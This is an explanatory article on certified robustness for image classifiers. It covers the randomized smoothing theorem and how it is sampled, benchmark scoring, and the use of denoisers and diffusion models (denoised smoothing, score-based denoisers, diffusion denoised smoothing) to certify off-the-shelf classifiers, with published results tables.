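# Denoisers, diffusion models and external data in certified robustness

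## How random noise gives a certificate, and how it is scored

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose answers provably cannot change when someone alters the input by less than a stated amount. The main technique for full-scale image recognition is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee depends on how well the classifier handles noisy images, and most classifiers handle them badly. Since 2020, researchers have addressed this by first passing the noisy images through a denoiser, a network that removes noise. Since 2022, the denoiser has often been a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Certified accuracy has risen sharply. Some of the best-known systems also use images from outside the benchmark's training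 set, mainly to train the classifier rather than the diffusion model.

### Attacks and guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let x be the original image and δ the change, or perturbation. Research in this field mostly measures δ by its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel's colour values. Colour values here run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, convert a length of 1.0 to the 0-to-255 scale, where it is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. According to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, modern classifiers often fall to nearly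 0% accuracy when an attacker can use a perturbation of length 0.5.

Defences are either empirical or certified. An empirical defence has held up against the attacks people have tried on it. The usual example is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how many such defences worked against the known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakened them. A certified defence returns a label, a radius and a proof that no perturbation shorter than the radius changes the label.

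The proof shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's prediction can be confidently wrong and still have a valid certificate. The field's scores therefore count an image only if its predicted label is both certified and correct.

### The theorem

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f would give most often if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ fell independently on every colour value:

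g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed this construction as a provable defence, with a guarantee borrowed from the mathematics of differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved the guarantee with tools from information theory. Both results understated how robust the smoothed classifier really was. Cohen and colleagues found the exact bound. Let p_A be the vote share, the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. Then g keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than

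R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The runner-up can hold at most the votes that the winner lacks, so 1 − p_A can stand in for p_B, and the formula shrinks to its one-sided form:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is positive exactly when the winner has more than half the votes, and it never exceeds the two-sided radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that the two-sided form can still give a radius when the winner has only a plurality, but it needs valid bounds on many class probabilities at once, which is awkward with a thousand classes. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, so the simpler form usually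 gives a radius that is only slightly smaller.

The proof is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. The noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud, shifted by δ. The clouds overlap, so a classifier that gives label A to most of the first cloud cannot withhold it from all that much of the second. How much could it withhold? Imagine an opponent who may design f freely, as long as a share p_A of the first cloud gets label A. The opponent will spend those A's where the second cloud is thinnest, which means on the side facing away from δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, shows that the best design is a flat cut at right angles to δ, with A on the far side. Under that worst-case classifier, label A's share of the shifted cloud is

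Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The argument holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size, it can behave randomly, and it can be two networks in a row, which permits a denoiser in front of the classifier. The bound is also tight in the sense that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone, because the flat-cut classifier fits those probabilities and fails just beyond R. But a real network need not look like a flat cut, and Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every distance while the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the true one, sometimes far below it, which leaves room for tighter certificates that use more information about f.

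### From the theorem to a procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore supply two sampling procedures, one to predict and one to certify.

Prediction takes less computation than certification. The procedure draws n noisy copies, counts the labels, and tests whether the gap between the top two could be due to chance. If fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, it returns the most common label; otherwise it abstains. The chance of returning a label other than g(x) is then at most α. On ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate does not rule out abstention. An attacker can look for a perturbation inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied, which would make the procedure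 abstain often even though the label g(x) has not changed.

Certification takes more work:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger batch of n copies, and count the number k that receive the guessed label.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
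4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh, because reusing the copies that helped to pick the winner would bias its vote share upward. A wrong guess in the first step doesn't invalidate the guarantee and usually leads to an abstention. The standard choice for the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for a proportion. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

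With the usual α of 0.001, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, treats even this rate as disqualifying for security-critical uses. The objection is fair where a guarantee must be absolute, but it matters much less for comparing smoothed classifiers. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for faulty certificates across a whole test set, and on their ImageNet classifier the corrected and uncorrected curves almost coincide.

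### A worked example, and a ceiling

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the target radius is 0.5. The radius is twice σ, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) must be at least 2, which means p_A must be at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. The base classifier can therefore mislabel at most about one noisy copy in 44. In practice it has to do slightly better, because the radius is computed from the lower bound on p_A and not from the raw count. It must label about 97.9% of the copies correctly with 100,000 copies, or 98.2% with 10,000.

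The vote share needed to certify the same radius falls as the noise increases, from 84.1% at σ = 0.5 to 69.1% at σ = 1.0. But noisier images are much harder to classify, and whether more noise helps overall depends on the base classifier.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which is below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this is about 3.8σ for 100,000 samples and 3.2σ for 10,000.

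| Noise level σ | Largest radius, 10,000 samples | Largest radius, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

Taking more samples raises the ceiling only slowly. By the same formula, reaching 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous copies, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. Near the ceiling, very few copies can be classified differently from the rest. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 from 10,000 samples, the base classifier can assign a different class to at most three copies. With 100,000 samples, the limit is about a hundred, a rate more than three times as high.

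This ceiling is why published tables are full of zeros. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified a classifier at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 samples per image, and the classifier scored 11.2% at radius 1.5 and exactly zero at 1.75. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 samples on the same benchmark. An older, noise-trained classifier at the same noise level still scored 4.8% at 1.75 and reached zero only at 2.0. The first classifier scored zero at 1.75 because 10,000 samples are too few to certify a radius that large, not because it had become useless. Anyone comparing two results at a large radius should check the number of samples first.

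### The benchmarks, and pretraining

Most papers use two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet-1k, usually called ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in a thousand classes, normally given to classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

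Certified scores at the same radius, such as 0.5, are not directly comparable between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because ImageNet images are larger. A larger image can take more noise before its subject becomes unrecognisable, since neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the noise averages out. Cohen and colleagues show that any smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images of twice the width and height that certifies twice the radius, by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels.

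ImageNet-21k is the larger collection from which ImageNet-1k derives, with roughly 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Researchers seldom report certified accuracy on it. They use it for pretraining, which means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a specific task with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. The network keeps much of what it learned from the larger dataset. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Carlini and colleagues mainly used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It labels 97.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a second classifier, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, reaches 95.2%. Anyone who downloads the first classifier is relying on millions of outside images, even if they never handle those images themselves.

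### Certified accuracy

The standard score is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. At r = 0, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images, called clean accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) that they trained separately at each noise level.

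| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Low noise gives the highest certified accuracy at small radii, but it can't certify anything beyond a maximum radius. High noise extends that maximum and lowers clean accuracy by 23 points. Most comparisons reduce such a table to one line by taking the best entry in each column, here 67, 49, 37, 29, 19, 15 and 12. Carlini and colleagues do this with the same three noise levels, and print each model's clean accuracy beside its certified score.

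Sun and colleagues make a good case for the practice in their 2024 paper. They argue that it is sensible to choose the radius you care about and then build the best system for that radius. They prefer this to the average certified radius, a popular single-number summary, because a trivial classifier that always names the same class can push that average as high as one likes, given enough samples. They also propose reporting the whole distribution of p_A. Still, the best-of-each-column line is easy to misread, because no single classifier achieves it. A user has to choose a noise level before knowing how large an attack will be, and then gets a single row. Sun and colleagues start from this problem in their 2025 work. They found that the noise level giving the largest radius varies a good deal from image to image, and that no single setting does well at both small and large radii.

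Certification is so slow that researchers certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only a sample of ImageNet. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, the full ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, the figure given in *RRISE* (2026). For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 500 images with 100,000 noisy copies each, and Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images with 10,000 copies each. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 2.2 points with 500 images and 1.6 with 1,000. A gap of a point or two between ImageNet results on different samples is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

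### Why ordinary classifiers fail under noise

The theorem accepts any base classifier, but one that often misclassifies noisy images has a low vote share, which gives a small radius or none. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, while the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level is 0.95. For an ImageNet image, the typical length is about 97. In so many dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies land near the original. Cohen and colleagues describe natural images and their noisy versions as occupying virtually disjoint regions, so a network trained on clean images has not been trained on anything like the noisy ones.

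In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed pretrained classifiers without changing them to measure how much accuracy they lost. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 certified 4% of images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 12%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images certified 52%, with a clean accuracy of 70%. On CIFAR-10, the standard classifier's clean accuracy after smoothing was 9%, no better than guessing.

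Cohen and colleagues' remedy was to train the base classifier on noisy images. This works, but it requires a separate network for each noise level, since certified accuracy drops when the training noise and the smoothing noise differ. It also forgoes existing large pretrained classifiers, which do well on clean images. To use those classifiers unchanged, Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser to process the noisy images before classification.

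## Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier

Salman and colleagues considered an existing classifier whose weights can't be changed. Retraining it may cost too much, or it may belong to a company that only sells access to its predictions. Their method, denoised smoothing, trains a second network, the denoiser D, to run in front of this classifier f. Each noisy copy x + ε passes through D and then f, so the base classifier is now the composition f(D(x + ε)).

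### One certificate for two networks

The smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the proof and the sampling procedure stay the same. A poor denoiser shrinks the certified radius or leads to an abstention, but the remaining certificates are equally valid.

The noise must be added before the denoiser D. An attacker changes the image that enters the system, and the theorem compares the noise distributions around the original and altered images. Noise added after D would only protect against changes to D's output, and a small change to the input could produce a large change in that output.

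The guarantee covers the whole system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote, but not the classifier f on its own. An attacker who can send images straight to f can still use every adversarial example that worked before. The owner would therefore have to route all traffic through the full system and run f many times per image.

### Removing noise that the defender added

Denoised smoothing resembles older defences that clean an image before classifying it. Those defences were empirical and tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that survived the cleaning.

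One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Salman and colleagues' paper, took their method for a defence of this older kind and asked for evidence that it would hold up when the attacker had access to the denoiser. Salman and colleagues replied that such access makes no difference. Unlike the older defences, theirs uses the denoiser to make the pretrained classifier accurate under Gaussian noise, which the defender adds and whose distribution the defender knows exactly.

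Suppose an attacker submits x + δ. The system adds its own noise ε, so the denoiser receives x + δ + ε. The denoiser may remove ε and leave δ intact without weakening the guarantee, because the theorem already accounts for the worst effect that a δ of that length could have on the vote. Training therefore needs only clean images and randomly generated noise, with no adversarial examples or guesses about future attacks.

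Putting a denoising network in front of a classifier was not new in certified robustness either. Lecuyer and colleagues had done it, and a second reviewer thought this left little novelty. According to the NeurIPS reply, the earlier work used the denoiser to speed up the training of large certified models, while the purpose of denoised smoothing is to certify an already-trained model.

### What the denoiser learns to do

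The simplest training objective is the mean squared error between the denoised image and the original:

L_MSE = E‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

The objective averages over training images and random noise. It involves no labels and no classifier, so one denoiser can serve many classifiers. The best possible denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. Where those images differ in fine detail, the average is blurred. The objective also weights every pixel equally, although a classifier may depend heavily on a few small features.

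The stability loss brings the classifier in. Let F_c(z) be the probability that the pretrained classifier assigns to class c for an image z, and let f(x) be its label for the clean image. Then

L_Stab = E[−log F_f(x)(D(x + ε))].

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, and it is small when the classifier confidently gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The target is the classifier's own label for the clean image, so unlabelled images are enough. But when the classifier gets a clean image wrong, the denoiser learns to preserve the mistake. Salman and colleagues also mention a classification objective in their reply. *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, 2021) criticises that objective for tying the denoiser to one classifier.

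Salman and colleagues combine the two losses by training the denoiser on mean squared error first and then fine-tuning it on stability. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, write the combination as a single sum, L_MSE + γL_Stab, where γ sets the balance. Combined training produces images with visible artefacts, but they certify better than the cleaner-looking images from training on mean squared error alone. Salman and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning customises the denoiser to the classifier, but they leave the question open.

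### With and without access to the classifier

The stability loss requires gradients, which measure how each pixel of the denoised image affects the classifier's output. A defender who has the classifier's weights can compute these gradients by backpropagation and use them to update the denoiser while the classifier stays frozen. Salman and colleagues call this the white-box setting, referring to the defender's knowledge of the classifier rather than the attacker's.

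In the black-box setting, the defender can only submit images to the classifier and read its predictions. The defender can still train a denoiser with mean squared error. For the stability loss, Salman and colleagues train the denoiser against surrogate classifiers, which are other networks for the same task whose weights the defender has, and then place it in front of the target classifier. Their released code can train against several surrogates at once.

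A reviewer objected that training surrogates breaks the promise to avoid retraining. That promise concerned the target classifier, which is still not retrained. But training surrogates takes work, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender has to know enough about the target to choose a suitable surrogate, which may be difficult for a medical system, for example.

### What the denoiser gained

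The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures with and without a denoiser come from Salman and colleagues. The figures for classifiers trained on noisy images, following Cohen and colleagues, are those Lee lists.

| Benchmark | Base classifier | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
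| CIFAR-10 | Black-box denoiser | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained classifier | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| ImageNet | No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Black-box denoiser | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet | White-box denoiser | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained classifier | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |

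The white-box denoiser also raises clean accuracy on ImageNet to 60%, ten points below that of the noise-trained classifier.

Lack of access to the classifier's weights limits the method much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, access adds 21 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and brings the denoiser within four points of the noise-trained classifier at every radius. On ImageNet, it adds only two points at radius 0.5, leaving a gap of 19. That gap widens with the radius, from 12 points at 0.25 to 25 at 1.0. Fitting the denoiser more closely to the classifier evidently did little for large images under heavy noise.

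### Commercial services, and training from queries alone

Salman and colleagues also tried their denoisers on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and obtained certified predictions from all of them without seeing the underlying models. In the test code that Microsoft released, the "true" label is the service's own answer for the clean image, so a certified success here, unlike in the table, means that the service kept its answer, whether or not that answer was right. With the code's default settings, certifying one label takes 1,100 queries to the service, each with a noisy copy of the image at σ = 0.25. The confidence bound uses 1,000 of those copies, which limits the certified radius to about 0.62.

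Later work dropped the surrogates and trained the denoiser directly on the target classifier's outputs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing gradients by nudging the classifier's input in random directions and measuring how the output changes. The variance of this estimate grows with the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With 192 directions per estimate, the resulting system certified only 5.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 30.2% for a denoiser trained with true gradients in the same experiment. To reduce the number of values, they placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. This network compresses an image to a short code and expands it again, so they could estimate gradients for the code instead of the full image. At a radius of about 0.25, certified accuracy rose from 19.2% to 54.9%.

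Compression loses detail, which does more harm on larger images. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) describes the autoencoder approach as failing on high-dimensional datasets. *DeepZero* (2023) compared methods on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at radius 0.5. The autoencoder method reached 43.1% certified accuracy, a gradient-trained denoiser reached 68.9%, and DeepZero's own query-only method, which needs no autoencoder, reached 61.8%. Training without gradients is therefore workable, though its result was seven points lower than training with gradients, on a much easier task than the full thousand classes.

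### A learned score function as the denoiser

Lee took the denoiser from generative modelling, the branch of machine learning that produces new images. The score of a noisy image y is the gradient of log p_σ(y), where p_σ is the probability density of images with noise at level σ. It gives the direction in which a small change to y would raise its probability fastest. Given a network s that estimates the score, the denoiser is

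D(y) = y + σ²s(y; σ).

The formula follows from the noise being Gaussian. Differentiating p_σ shows that the true score equals (E[x | y] − y)/σ², where E[x | y] is the average clean image given the noisy one. Rearranging gives E[x | y], which also minimizes mean squared error. The training loss is essentially the same too, because substituting the formula for D into Lee's objective turns it, at each noise level, into squared error divided by 2σ².

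Lee used an architecture designed for image generation and trained it on 20 noise levels at once, from 0.05 to 1.0, so one network per benchmark served every σ. Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for each. A version that denoises in many small steps also handled Laplace and uniform noise, which are used to certify against perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes. Before Lee, Saremi and Srivastava (2020) had used such an estimator for certification in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*. They derived it from a learned density and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

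At radius 0.5, Lee's one-step denoiser certified 42% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that this work brought no significant improvement in accuracy, probably because the generative models of the time were not good enough. That is fair for CIFAR-10 if Lee's denoiser is compared with the white-box denoiser, which certified 41%, but on ImageNet Lee's gained eight points over the white-box denoiser. The black-box denoiser is a closer comparison because Lee's network was also trained without a classifier. Lee's denoiser beat it at radius 0.5 by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, however, Lee's certified 6%, less than either of the earlier denoisers.

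Lee also put four different CIFAR-10 classifiers behind the same denoiser, and the ones with higher ordinary accuracy certified more images. When a denoiser isn't trained for a particular classifier, switching to a better classifier can improve certification without retraining the denoiser.

### Why a gap remained

Salman and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 denoisers on CIFAR-10 and their ImageNet denoisers on ImageNet, as did Lee. Carlini and colleagues list both systems as using no extra data, so a difference in data does not explain the gap to noise-trained classifiers in these benchmark results. For the commercial services, however, an outsider cannot tell what images the owners used for training.

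Salman and colleagues expected their method to perform no better than Cohen and colleagues' method, which trains the classifier itself on noisy images. Such a classifier can learn to rely on features that survive the noise, whereas a fixed classifier has to process the denoiser's blurred output as if it were an ordinary photograph. This is a reason to expect a gap, but it does not prove that one must exist. A denoiser and a classifier together form one larger network, and the theorem does not cap its performance below that of a classifier trained on noise. Lee's system had already matched Cohen and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, with 60% against 59%.

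The denoisers also had room to improve. A reviewer noticed that the gap on ImageNet grew when the classifier changed from a ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues replied that larger classifiers might need different denoisers, and that they did not claim to have found the best way to train one. Carlini and colleagues later found that one weakness was training each denoiser on a single noise level, as Salman and colleagues had done. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier labelled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained on that noise level alone. The same classifier labelled 68.1% correctly when the denoiser was trained on σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together.

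## Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Salman and colleagues ended their paper with the open task of training a denoiser good enough for a fixed classifier to certify as many images as a noise-trained one. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached that level for small radii without training anything. They put a diffusion model that OpenAI had released for generating images in front of a published image classifier, and ran Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure on the pair. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing, or DDS, and write that it needs no new technical ideas. On ImageNet it certified 71% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

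### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at every strength from barely visible to overwhelming. Its designers lay out a schedule of timesteps t, and at each timestep a constant α_t sets the mixture of image and noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I).

Here x is a clean training image with colour values from −1 to 1. As t increases, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t changes from mostly image to mostly noise. Each training example combines a random image, a random timestep and random noise ε. The network estimates ε from x_t and t. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, and training uses no labels.

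An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, because the equation above can be solved for x. With ε_θ(x_t, t) for the network's output, the result is

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t.

This calculation is called one-shot denoising. Because the loss is squared error, the ideal x̂ is the average clean image given the noisy one, as with Lee's score-based denoiser. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, credit Lee with first exploring the link between diffusion models and randomized smoothing.

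Generating a new image takes much longer than denoising with DDS, which computes x̂ only once. The program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the schedule. At each step it computes x̂, blends it with the current noisy image, adds a little fresh noise, and moves to the next lower timestep. A full run can take hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Matching the noise

Randomized smoothing and diffusion models describe noise differently. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise to it, giving x + σε, while a diffusion model expects a faded image. Multiplying the smoothed copy by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σε, which has the right form if √α_t · σ equals √(1 − α_t). Squaring and rearranging gives the one formula that DDS adds to denoised smoothing:

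σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

The σ in this formula has to be on the diffusion model's scale. Certified results use pixels from 0 to 1, but the diffusion model uses pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise. So σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0, and α_t = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Without the doubling, α_t would be 0.8, and the network would run at a timestep meant for half as much noise. The last column below gives each timestep's position on the cosine schedule recommended by Nichol and Dhariwal, who developed the CIFAR-10 diffusion model.

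| σ, pixels 0 to 1 | σ, pixels −1 to 1 | α_t | Multiply image by | Position in schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.894 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 70% |

The whole procedure is then:

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
2. Put the noisy copy on the −1 to 1 scale, find the timestep that matches σ, and multiply the copy by √α_t.
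3. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep and compute x̂.
4. Give x̂ to the classifier and record its label.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the labels, and compute the radius from the vote share as before.

Steps 1 to 4 make up one call to the base classifier. Carlini and colleagues implement these steps and the voting in under 15 lines of code. They compute the radius on the −1 to 1 scale and halve it at the end to make it comparable with other published radii.

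Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match is rarely exact. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the rule as a search for the nearest timestep. A small mismatch can lower the vote share but leaves the certificate valid.

### One pass or many

Although a diffusion model is built for hundreds of small steps, the denoiser stops after the first. This is partly to save computation, since certification already needs thousands of noisy copies of each image and the full process would multiply the work on each copy. Carlini and colleagues also found that classifiers recognise one-shot outputs more accurately than the sharper images the full process produces.

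They explain this as a loss of information about the original. The first pass can use everything the noisy copy still contains about x. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information, and the fine detail that appears along the way is invented. In their examples at σ = 1.0, the one-shot images are blurred but mostly faithful, while the full process produces convincing photographs whose content has changed. The denoiser is then in effect doing part of the classification, and chance helps determine which object appears.

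A theorem by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, makes the difference precise. Let y be the noisy image and p the probability density of clean images. An ideal reverse process returns a random clean image x with density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)).

The full process draws one plausible original at random, favouring images that are common and close to y. One-shot denoising approximates the average of all such draws, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) also shows theoretically.

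*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two possible images, the single numbers +1 and −1, which are equally common. For a noisy value y, the one-shot output is tanh(y/σ²), which lies between the two images. The random process returns +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)) and −1 otherwise. If the original is +1, σ is 1 and the classifier uses the sign of its input, the one-shot output is classified correctly whenever y is positive, which happens 84.1% of the time. The random process gives the correct answer only 77.5% of the time, because it sometimes returns −1 even when y is positive.

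The example also shows a weakness of the average: at y = 0.3, the one-shot output is about 0.29, which is neither of the two images. A sign test can still classify this output, but a real classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on a blur between two of them.

A deterministic sampler avoids both problems. It takes many steps along a fixed path from the noisy image to a clean one and adds no fresh noise. In the two-image example, every positive y ends at +1 and every negative y at −1, so the output is always the more likely of the two real images. Carlini and colleagues tried one such sampler, EDM, which takes 18 steps and 35 passes through the network. The table gives noisy accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of single noisy copies that a classifier labels correctly after denoising.

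| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One-shot | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | One-shot | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer | EDM sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

At σ = 1.0, the sampler adds 18 points for the Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, and only three for the vision transformer, which leaves the two classifiers almost level. The Wide-ResNet therefore did worse under one-shot denoising mostly because it handles blurred inputs poorly, since the noisy images contained enough information for it to do much better.

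Xiao and colleagues instead varied the number of random steps. When they classified a single draw per noisy copy, more steps lowered certified accuracy. They suspect that the added randomness more often moved the image into a region with the wrong label. More steps helped only when they took a vote over many draws per copy, which multiplies the computation again.

The main results of Carlini and colleagues all use one-shot denoising. Li and colleagues later tried to get the sampler's advantage in a single pass. Their denoiser is a consistency model, a network that learns to map any point on the deterministic path directly to the path's end. A realistic output can still show the wrong object, so they fine-tuned the network to keep its output perceptually close to the original image. They report an average gain of 5% over one-shot denoising with a standard diffusion model, using the same amount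 of computation. At σ = 0.25, fine-tuning on perceptual distance cut the FID, a measure of how far a set of images departs from real ones, from 60 to 21. Fine-tuning on squared error raised it to 102, as expected, because that loss rewards averages.

### Why a generator makes a good denoiser

DDS uses a diffusion model for only a single pass, yet it beats a network trained for exactly that job. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues trained seven new diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their training noise levels. They then measured the percentage of denoised images that the same off-the-shelf vision transformer labelled correctly.

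| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| All from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained on one noise level is nearly useless at other levels, and even at its own level it performs worse than denoisers trained on a wider range. At σ = 0.5, accuracy rises from 60.1% with single-level training to 72.3% with full diffusion training. At σ = 0.25, adding only weaker noise to the training raises accuracy by 5.5 points. Carlini and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

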